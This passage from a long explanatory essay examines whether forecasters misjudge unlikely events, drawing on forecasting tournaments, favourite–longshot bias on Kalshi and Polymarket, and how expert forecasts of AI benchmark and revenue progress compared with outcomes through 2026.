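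The size of the exaggeration depends on how impatient the forecaster is. If points awarded early are worth 1 + r times as much to them as points awarded late, someone who privately estimates a probability p does best by reporting

p(1 + r) / (1 + pr)

If early points are worth 1.5 times as much (r = 0.5), a forecaster who thinks an event has a 1% chance should report about 1.5%. For probabilities this small, the incentive multiplies the estimate by almost 1 + r.

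Hoga and Lehmann compared 202 people's forecasts of 775 scheduled events and 798 unscheduled events that could happen early. Among events given a 25% chance, 23.2% of the scheduled ones happened, but only 17.1% of the unscheduled ones. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for question topic and compared each forecaster's two sets of answers. They conclude that impatience causes it. But the unscheduled questions may mostly ask whether something new will happen, and people may overestimate the chance of a change once a question has described it. Adjusting for topic would not remove that difference. On either explanation, forecasters overestimated the probability of the unscheduled events.

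### Questions that are still open

Hoga and Lehmann used only questions whose deadlines had passed. Before its deadline, a question can be scored only if its event has already happened, so including such questions would have hidden part of the error through the bias that Lehmann demonstrated.

Counting every question with a known answer can make perfectly calibrated forecasters appear to underestimate unlikely events. Suppose a website has 1,000 finished questions with a forecast of 1%, and ten of the events happened. It also has 1,000 questions with the same forecast and several years left to run, and four of those events have already happened. Counting the known answers gives 14 events in 1,004 questions, a rate of 1.4%, which is about 40% higher than the forecast. This count leaves out the 996 open questions, nearly all of which will end in "no".

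The mistake can also make bad forecasts look good. If only seven events had happened among the finished questions, the forecasters' 1% would have been too high. Adding the four early events would raise the apparent rate to 1.1% and hide the overestimate. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record, but readers who informally list predictions that have "already come true" usually do not.

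### The 2022 tournament

The largest attempt to score forecasts of catastrophe is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock helped to found, ran it from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams, who wrote up its results on biological threats, reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. They first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons, then joined teams and tried to persuade each other.

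*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither group's arguments changed the other's views much in four months. People still disagreed about an alarming scenario after hearing the case for it at length, so their disagreement was not simply due to one side never having considered it.

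The tournament asked 172 questions, and 38 had known answers by mid-2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the clearest errors outside AI were overly optimistic forecasts about climate technology. The typical superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the typical expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Both groups underestimated progress in AI.

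Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than members of the public. But the average participant did not beat a forecast that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the average participant. It may have slightly beaten the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend forecast.

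The no-change rule is close to Alexander's rock, and it won partly for the reason Alexander gave. Many of the 38 questions concerned events that were unlikely within two or three years and did not happen. A forecaster who gave such an event a sensible 3% scored slightly worse than the rule, which gave it zero. Even if all 38 questions had concerned independent rare events and none had happened, the result would have ruled out only rates above about 8%. The rule's win is therefore weak evidence that people overestimate the probability of unlikely events, and no evidence that assigning them zero is safe.

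The open questions are a problem here too. One of the 38 questions asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. An AI system reached that standard in 2025. If progress had been slower, the question would still be open and the forecasters' caution would not yet count against them. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030.

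The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, so accurate forecasts of things like hydrogen prices don't show whose estimates of catastrophe are better.

### What the questions leave out

Most tournament questions are about ordinary events. IARPA's included whether a country would leave the European Union by a given date and whether Japan's Nikkei share index would close above 9,500. Tetlock's long-range study left out countries such as Iceland and Fiji, which almost nobody expects to build a nuclear weapon. It also covered only kinds of change that had happened in between 5% and 25% of cases over 25 years. Researchers have good reason to choose such questions, because they learn almost nothing about calibration from events that never happen. But a study that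 excludes everything rarer than 5% cannot show how people treat the scenarios they find absurd.

Williams describes how teams in the 2022 tournament answered questions about biological attacks and pandemics that would kill more than 1% of humanity. For pandemics of that size, most teams started from a historical rate of about 0.3% a year, which implies a 20–24% chance by 2100, and then lowered their estimates because modern medicine is better. For biological attacks, most forecasters counted only past attacks that met the question's definition, and for most questions there were none. They then considered motives, and one wrote, "I'm struggling to see the incentive for a state" to use such weapons when others are easier to aim.

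Those estimates may be too low, because the modern record is short and leaving out attempted attacks discards much of the evidence about who wants such weapons. But the forecasters did not treat the scenario as absurd. They looked for precedents, considered technology and gave reasons. The tournament's rules encouraged this by asking for a number and a written argument. An official who receives an odd warning on a busy day does not have to give either, so good calibration in a tournament does not show that the same people would weigh the warning properly at work.

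Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are badly suited to producing usable forecasts of existential threats, because the outcomes arrive slowly and nobody knows which short-run events would show who is right. Because nobody can draw a random sample of all possible questions, Tetlock and colleagues suggest, as a partial remedy, that people who disagree about how predictable the world is take turns nominating them. Someone who believes that forecasters underrate outlandish scenarios could then submit some with clear deadlines, but would need to submit hundreds and accept in advance that most will not happen.

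## Betting markets, where long shots tend to be overpriced

Forecasting tournaments cover only the questions their organisers choose. Betting exchanges cover many more, including whether Jesus Christ will return before the end of the year. Bettors also stake their own money, which gives them a reason to answer carefully.

Two large exchanges are Kalshi, which got a US federal licence in 2020, and Polymarket, where people pay in a cryptocurrency. Both sell yes-or-no contracts, in which a Yes share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, and a No share pays the reverse. The two prices add up to about $1, because someone who owns one of each will receive $1. Someone who buys many Yes shares at 8 cents breaks even if 8% of them pay, so people read the price as a probability of 8%.

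A share's price only approximates the probability that it will pay. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged people who accepted an offer on the exchange a fee of 7 cents × P × (1 − P), where P is the price in dollars. On a 5-cent share the fee was about a third of a cent, so the buyer broke even only if about 5.3% of such shares paid. The price can also differ from traders' average belief. The economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 that, if all traders stake everything they have on the side they prefer, a price P is compatible with any average belief between P² and 2P − P². At 5 cents, that range is 0.25% to 9.75%. Researchers therefore have to count how often 5-cent shares pay to find the probability that matches the price.

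### Cheap contracts on Kalshi

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. They took the last price before each market closed and, where people had traded earlier, one price a day for up to ten days before that. Counting both sides of each trade gave them 313,972 prices.

People who bought shares for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees. Shares above 50 cents earned a small profit. Economists call this pattern the favourite–longshot bias, and they first documented it at racetracks.

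Bürgi and colleagues summarise the bias with a straight line, which they fitted to the Yes shares. With prices in cents and win rates in per cent, the line is

win rate = price − 1.736 + 0.034 × price

| Price of a Yes share | Win rate on the line | Average return before fees |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 3.4% | −31% |
| 10 cents | 8.6% | −14% |
| 20 cents | 18.9% | −5% |
| 50 cents | 50.0% | 0% |
| 90 cents | 91.3% | +1.5% |
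| 95 cents | 96.5% | +1.6% |

The errors are small in percentage points, but 1.6 cents is almost a third of a 5-cent stake. The line can't be right for the very cheapest shares, because it gives a 1-cent share a negative win rate. The average loss for the whole band exceeds 60%, so losses on the cheapest shares must be heavier than the table suggests.

Kalshi's rules guarantee some of this overpricing, because every price is a whole number of cents from 1 to 99. If an event has a one in 10,000 chance of happening, even a 1-cent Yes share costs 100 times what it is worth.

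Bürgi and colleagues also compared people who post offers with people who accept them. Those who accepted offers lost 31% on the average contract, and those who posted them lost 10%. Both groups lost money on cheap contracts, which is a problem for the theory that traders merely disagree and are right on average. In the paper's model, such traders would profit most by posting offers to buy cheap shares, but the people who did so on Kalshi lost money.

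The model fits the data only if the average trader's belief lies a little closer to 50% than the truth does:

average belief = true probability + β × (50% − true probability)

The best fits have β between 0.06 and 0.12, and the paper uses 0.09. For an event with a true chance of 15%, the average belief is then about 18%. The authors call this bias modest, which is fair for a 15% event, but the same formula turns a true chance of 1% into a belief of 5.4%, and one in 10,000 into 4.5%. The last figure is hard to accept as a description of what people think about very remote events.

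The model also assumes that everybody trades to make a profit. Some people may knowingly pay 5 cents for a 3% chance because they enjoy the prospect of winning 20 times their stake, as lottery players do. The price would then be too high even though nobody had misjudged the probability. Prices alone cannot distinguish this from misjudgment, so the Kalshi results are better evidence that long shots are overpriced than that bettors overestimate their chances.

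The paper reports some signs that the bias weakened in 2025, but its line for that year still implies that a 5-cent Yes share wins only about 3.3% of the time, so the improvement was mostly at higher prices.

### Where the bias weakens or reverses

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that the meaning of a price depends on the subject and on how long the contract has left to run. Le measured the bias with a number b, which converts a price P into an estimate of the true chance:

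true chance = P^b / (P^b + (1 − P)^b)

If b is 1, prices are accurate. If b is above 1, long shots are overpriced and favourites are underpriced. If b is below 1, the reverse is true. The table applies Le's values for Kalshi to a share that costs 10 cents.

| Subject | Last hour | One to two days before closing | More than a month before closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 5.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
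| Sports | 8.2% | 8.5% | 2.1% |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 10.2% | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| Finance | 10.8% | 14.2% | 6.7% |
| Weather | 18.0% | 10.6% | 4.7% |
| Entertainment | 14.4% | 13.6% | 10.8% |

Long shots are most overpriced in politics and, for most subjects, in contracts with more than a month to run. The bias nearly vanishes for sports within two days of closing. It reverses in the last hour of a weather market, when a 10-cent share is worth about 18 cents. The same ranking holds on Polymarket for the three subjects Le could compare, with prices far more biased in politics than in sports or cryptocurrency.

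The individual figures are rough because these conversions leave out a second term in Le's equation, which allows for Yes shares in general paying out too often or too seldom for their price. Le also excluded prices below 5 cents and above 95, which sensibly avoids distortions from one-cent price steps, but the strangest scenarios usually trade below 5 cents.

Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, found a similar change over time in bets on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. Long shots were overpriced by about 0.9 cents two days ahead and slightly underpriced three to nine hours ahead. The error was larger for favourites, which were about 10 cents too expensive six hours before the day's peak. In the paper's test using July 2026 prices, betting against every long shot 30 to 48 hours ahead won 97.8% of 11,924 bets but still lost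 a little money before fees, because each win paid so little. The literature survey in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites a reverse bias in betting on American baseball and ice hockey, where long shots were underpriced.

The evidence from Polymarket as a whole is weaker than the evidence from Kalshi. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million trades and counted any purchase below 10 cents as a long shot. Long shots lost 19% when every dollar counted equally, though the margin of error runs from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. They lost 6% when every contract counted equally. They gained 4% when related contracts, such as those on the candidates in an election, were grouped into one event and every event counted equally. The result depends on the weighting because long shots did worse in events with many contracts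 and in those that attracted the most money.

Long shots in politics and cryptocurrency lost money on both of the paper's main measures. Long shots in sports made a small profit when each contract counted equally and a larger profit when each dollar counted equally, although both gains could be luck.

When every contract counts equally, Polymarket's long shots paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied, yet their average return was negative. The same pricing error is a larger share of a lower price, so losses on the cheapest shares outweighed gains on the others. Polymarket's low prices therefore look better as probability estimates than cheap shares do as bets.

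Most of these contracts concerned temperatures, share prices, elections and sports matches. None of the studies sorted them by how strange they sounded, so the overpricing of long shots is direct evidence about improbable events but only indirect evidence about absurd ones.

### The contract on Christ's return

In 2025 Polymarket let people bet on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. They staked about $3.3 million, mostly on No (Bloomberg, *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket*, 2026). On April 3 the price of Yes was 3% (Firstpost). A similar contract for 2026 had drawn $45 million in trades by mid-March (Fortune, 2026) and over $70 million by December (Parry, *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?*, 2026). In that contract, Yes stayed between 1% and 4% for most of the year.

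An outlandish scenario could trade at 3% even if every trader thought it impossible, because a bet against it locks up money until the end of the year. The price therefore doesn't necessarily show that traders greatly overestimate the scenario's probability.

Suppose a US Treasury bill, a very safe loan to the government, pays 4% a year. Someone certain that Christ will not return can treat a No share as a loan that pays $1 on December 31. With t years left, $1 is worth 1/1.04^t today, so nobody who can buy Treasury bills should pay more than that for No. Since Yes and No add up to $1, the price of Yes will not fall below

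1 − 1/1.04^t

This is 3.8 cents with a full year left, 2.9 cents with nine months left, 1.9 cents with six months left, and about 0.3 cents in the last month. Firstpost reported a price of 3% in April, with nine months left, so interest alone accounts for almost all of the price at that point.

A trader who corrected the price would have gained almost nothing over Treasury bills. At 97 cents, 100,000 No shares cost $97,000 and earned $3,000 over nine months. Treasury bills would have earned about $2,900, without the risk that Polymarket might fail or settle the contract wrongly. The rules left the decision to a "consensus of credible sources", which is a vague standard for judging whether Christ had returned. People who bet against his return at the spring peak earned about 5.5% a year, 1.5 points more than Treasury bills, and that extra return may be roughly what traders wanted for taking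 these risks.

Interest explains why nobody pushes the price down to zero, but not why anybody buys Yes. One theory, which Parry describes, is that buyers expect to sell before the year ends. If an exciting new market opens, people holding No will have to sell to get cash to bet on it, which pushes the price of No down and the price of Yes up. Something similar seems to have happened in the 2024 presidential election. In late October, Yes shares on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky, a safe Republican state, cost about 0.3 cents. By election day they cost about 1.5 cents, apparently because people who had bet against her there wanted money for other bets. Anyone who bought in October and sold on election day got back five times their stake.

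Other buyers' motives had even less to do with religion. In February 2026 the price of Yes in the market on Christ's return rose from under 2% to about 4%. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* attributes the rise to a second market on whether the first would climb above 5%, which gave people who had bet on a rise a reason to buy Yes in the first. Some buyers may also have been joking, and a few may have believed Christ would return, but we can't tell from the price how many there were of each.

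Locked-up money cannot explain the bias in general. Bürgi and colleagues looked at contracts with no more than ten days left. Interest at 4% adds only about 0.1 cents to the price of Yes on these contracts, but their fitted line puts a 5-cent share 1.6 cents above its worth. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe compared events in which Polymarket lets traders put up less cash to sell overpriced shares with events in which it does not. If locked-up cash caused the bias, buyers of long shots should have lost less where traders needed less cash, but they lost more. Other differences between the events could be responsible. Interest matters most for contracts with months or years to run, and bets on drastic changes to the world are likely to be of this kind.

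### Scenarios without a price

A scenario has a market price only after somebody has thought of it, written rules for settling it and found people willing to trade. By then it has a name, which tends to raise estimates in laboratory experiments too. A listing also brings together the few people who want to buy Yes, while those who find the idea ridiculous affect the price only if they tie up money to bet against it. A strange scenario can therefore be overpriced even if most of the public would give it no chance. Unlisted scenarios have no price, so market prices are no evidence against the claim that people neglect them.

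Human extinction would be a poor subject for a contract even if an exchange listed it, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. Someone who believed there was a 10% chance of extinction within a year would have no financial reason to pay 10 cents for a Yes share and hold it to the end. A No share would pay $1 in every case where anyone could spend the money, so it would be worth as much as a Treasury bill that repays $1 after a year. At 4% interest, that is about 96.2 cents, which would put Yes at about 3.8 cents, the same as a Yes share on Christ's return with a year to run. The price would be the same whether the true chance of extinction was zero or 10%, unless the danger raised the interest rate by making people want their money sooner.

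## Forecasts of AI progress since 2022

Forecasts of AI capabilities can be checked within a few years, whereas nobody would be left to check a correct forecast of human extinction. Some of these capabilities sounded outlandish when people first gave them probabilities, so forecasts of them are a better test of whether forecasters underweight scenarios they find absurd than forecasts of hydrogen prices or a city's highest temperature.

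### The AI questions in the 2022 tournament

Four of the settled questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were about the abilities of AI systems. For three of them, forecasters predicted the best score that any system would reach on a standard test by a deadline. The tests were MATH, which has problems from school mathematics competitions; MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law and medicine; and QuALITY, which has questions about passages several thousand words long. The fourth was the question about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard that AI systems reached in July 2025.

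The table shows the probability that each group gave to results this good, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasters had already underestimated AI progress in a smaller contest. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, commissioned forecasts of AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The typical forecast for the best MATH score by mid-2022 was about 13%, but a model reached 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that by the contest's second year machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. Metaculus and Steinhardt did best. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025),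 however, says that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did, so it is unclear whether specialist knowledge reliably helped.

### Four questions or one surprise?

The four results in the tournament were correlated, because a company that trains a better model usually gets better scores in mathematics, reading and general knowledge together. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about one in 32,000 on the superforecasters' probabilities and about one in 500 on the experts', which would be strong evidence against both sets of forecasts. If all four depended entirely on one underlying rate of progress, the chance would equal that of the least likely result, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts.

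The same problem affects the comparison between the two groups. If the results are treated as independent, they are about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. If they are treated as one event, the ratio is between two and four, depending on which question represents the rest.

Statisticians have a rough formula for such cases. Suppose that n results have an average correlation of ρ (rho), where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. For estimating an average error, they are worth about as much as

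n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With a correlation of 0.7, four questions are worth about 1.3, and a hundred are worth about 1.4. Adding more AI questions to the same tournament would therefore have taught us little. Asking again a year later teaches more, because forecasters have had a chance to correct themselves and something different may go wrong.

### An expert panel asked in 2025

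The Forecasting Research Institute began collecting forecasts again in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry, alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

One question concerned FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best score at the time was 19%.

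| Deadline | Experts' median | Public's median | Best score reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 27% | 41% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 50% | |

Superforecasters gave much the same answers as experts. The miss for 2025 was ordinary, since the typical expert had given about a one in four chance of a score above 41%. The later forecasts were much worse. The typical expert gave a one in four chance of passing 93% by the end of 2030, and AI systems passed it more than four years before that deadline.

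In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue (the current rate of sales, scaled up to a year) by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But most other measures progressed at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

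Todd found that company leaders were generally too optimistic, but only slightly. Things they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

Todd was also too cautious, though Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast that AI would score 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but AI reached 53% a year before that date. Todd also reports having forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. However, the panel asked about 2025, 2027 and 2030, so the 32% was probably for 2025, which would make the error much smaller.

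The panel's forecasts kept falling behind AI progress in 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May about the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. When the survey opened, the best AI result was 1.5 hours. The typical expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR, the research group that makes the measurements, reported 3.1 hours for a preview of an Anthropic model.

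### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025. The question in this record closest to an absurd scenario is whether AI would solve another. Forecasters answered several versions of it.

In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, cited by Todd, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report from the same expert panel, the typical expert in August and September 2025 gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next one, on the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem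 be solved by AI?*, which opened in 2020.

In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved an important open problem by proving, in a form that a computer can check, that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds more by October.

The AI researchers' median was therefore 28 years too late, but the other forecasts are harder to grade. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explained in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute says so. The institute waits at least two years after publication, so a proof from September 2026 cannot qualify before September 2028, and the answer for 2027 will be no. The experts' 10% for that year will then look too high, even though AI solved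 the problem more than a year before the end of 2027.

Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because of this rule, but 40% for 2030, twice the typical expert's figure. Some of the panel's low numbers therefore came from the rule and are not evidence of disbelief. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) has a similar complication, because it requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median forecast in June 2026 was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters.

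A low forecast can also be right. Metaculus users gave a 0.8% chance that an AI system would solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems by July 2025, and none did.

### Did forecasters find it absurd?

Some people did reject such predictions as far-fetched. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that followed, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". But Marcus had been arguing for years that language models have basic flaws, so the phrase, like the Israeli officer's "imaginary", may have been shorthand for a considered view.

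The panel's written reasons are more informative, because members had to explain their numbers. People who gave a low chance of a Millennium problem being solved wrote that only one of the seven had been solved in 25 years, and that the Olympiad involves known techniques while these problems demand "truly out of the box thinking". Some thought current AI systems were the wrong type and that progress would need entirely new designs.

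The first argument may explain much of the result. If mathematicians solve one Millennium problem every 25 years on average, the chance of at least one solution is about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The typical expert gave 10%, 20% and 60%. The first two figures are almost exactly what a forecaster would get by using the old rate and assuming AI would help with the next solution. The match could be a coincidence, and individual answers varied widely, with a quarter of experts giving at least 50% for 2030. Still, a median so close to the historical rate doesn't suggest that strangeness pushed the estimates down. The old rate was the wrong guide because it reflected how fast human mathematicians work.

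The argument that language models are the wrong type of system is closer to what Schelling described. One mathematician on the panel, explaining a low forecast for FrontierMath, was "deeply skeptical" that language models could ever excel at complex mathematics and called them "linguistic pattern-replication machines". Such a belief lets a person dismiss a rising score without asking where it leads, much as the stereotype of incompetent Japanese pilots made a raid on Hawaii seem not worth considering. But the mathematician gave a reason about the evidence, and many people who knew the subject well shared the view. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had similar doubts about whether language models could forecast, because they seemed poor at producing new insights. In August 2026, after AI had solved important open problems, de Neufville (2026) withdrew the objection in *Tetlock Among the Machines*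 and judged that AI forecasters were now close to the best humans.

Superforecasters' unfamiliarity with the field probably explains part of the gap between them and experts. They are generalists, and in 2022 many had little reason to follow scores on machine-learning tests. By 2026 they had caught up. The typical superforecaster then expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time in 2028, while the typical expert expected this in 2030. A fixed aversion to strange outcomes would not have disappeared so quickly. Even people who follow the subject did not all have the same information. Mayland's higher figure for 2030 rested mainly on a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution to one Millennium problem might be a year and a half away, and Mayland pointed out that other forecasters may never have seen it.

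Experts missed too, and ignorance cannot explain their errors. The recollections of people who changed their minds offer some support for dismissal as an explanation. *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* summarises an essay by the journalist Dylan Matthews, who was sceptical in 2015, and lists three habits of thought behind such scepticism. These are assuming that mainstream institutions would be reacting if AI mattered, regarding futurism as unrigorous, and trusting evidence more than speculation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* recalls that when ChatGPT appeared, dismissiveness about language models was "more the norm than the exception". The first two habits let someone reject a forecast without reading the argument for it, so they count as dismissal in the sense used here. But both accounts rely on memory, and neither reports what probabilities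 the dismissive people assigned.

### Forecasters who expected drastic change

If disbelief were the main cause of the misses, people who already took drastic outcomes seriously should have done much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a survey of 421 such people, mostly junior AI professionals who had found it through an AI newsletter or social media. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

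| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer-security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
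| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents were nearly right about FrontierMath, whereas the expert panel, answering some months later, expected 31%. This is some evidence that an open mind about AI helped, but within the group, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

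Disbelief cannot explain the forecasters' worst error, which was about revenue. Many reasoned that revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had before. Tripling the $6.4 billion that the companies were actually earning at the end of 2024 gives $19 billion, but revenue grew 4.8 times. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Several had doubted that a model could give much help to someone without expert training.

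### Extending the trend

Extending the current trend beat the average participant in the 2022 tournament, but whether that would have predicted AI progress depends on how one draws the trend. On FrontierMath, for example, the panel's experts had two clear points to work from, a best score of 1% in June 2024 and 19% in April 2025.

A forecaster can extend this trend in a straight line, adding the same number of points each month. Another method uses the odds, meaning the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved. The odds rose about 22-fold in those ten months, and assuming they keep multiplying at that pace produces an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then steepens and levels off near 100%.

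| Method | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 34% | 50% |
| S-shaped curve | 77% | 98% |
| Actual best score | 41% | 94% |

The straight line was closer at first, but the curve was closer nine months later. Neither method was reliable, and the curve depends on a starting score of 1%, which is only a handful of problems. But both gave higher figures than the experts. The straight line would have reached 77% by the end of 2027, compared with the experts' 55%. The typical expert therefore expected progress to slow, and some wrote that the fastest progress was already over.

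Todd describes making the same two errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last or return to its earlier pace, so Todd's forecasts often fell between the two. Todd had also not appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. After correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025, Todd made more accurate forecasts.

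Expecting a fast trend to slow down is often wise, and forecasts that assumed an S-shaped curve for SWE-Bench Verified were too high. But progress can also speed up suddenly. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people, the best language models went from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses this example to show why many expected years of slow progress. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76%. No method that extended the earlier scores would have predicted this, so people could have missed it without finding it absurd.

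### Predictions that were too high

Doubters in 2022 could point to a long record of failed predictions. The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists many of them. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. That same year the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected humanlike computers by around 2010.

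Anyone who dismissed all of these predictions as fantasy was right that none would come true on time. The site collects only failed predictions, so we can't use it to estimate how often bold predictions about AI fail, but it shows why someone who had heard several of them might have stopped listening.

Driverless cars are a more recent case. In 2016 Lyft co-founder John Zimmer predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years, and in 2019 Elon Musk expected Tesla to have a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In the last quarter of 2024, driverless cars provided about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips, according to an estimate given to the expert panel. The panel's typical expert now expects 7.3% by the end of 2027. Mayland expects 2.2%, because however good the software becomes, the cars still need factories, money and permission from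 each city.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 had come true. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by then.

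This seems to contradict Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, but the two use different standards. The ledger counts a prediction as a failure if its deadline passes, even if the event happens a few months later, while Todd looked at how late events were. The ledger also consists of the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. The optimists' forecasts were more useful for estimating roughly when something would arrive, but anyone who bet on their exact dates would usually have lost.

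Cautious forecasts have been more accurate about the economy than about what AI systems can do. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on growth or employment by late 2026, and Todd counts that prediction as correct.

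## Probabilities for extreme AI outcomes

People who have thought hard about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 give probabilities that differ by more than a factor of 100, partly because they are answering different questions. The table lists the median answers from the main surveys.

| Date | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–October 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
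| June–October 2022 | Domain experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| April–May 2023 | Sceptics | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| April–May 2023 | Concerned experts | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
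| May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| November 2026 | 241 language models | Same question as the AI researchers | 10% |

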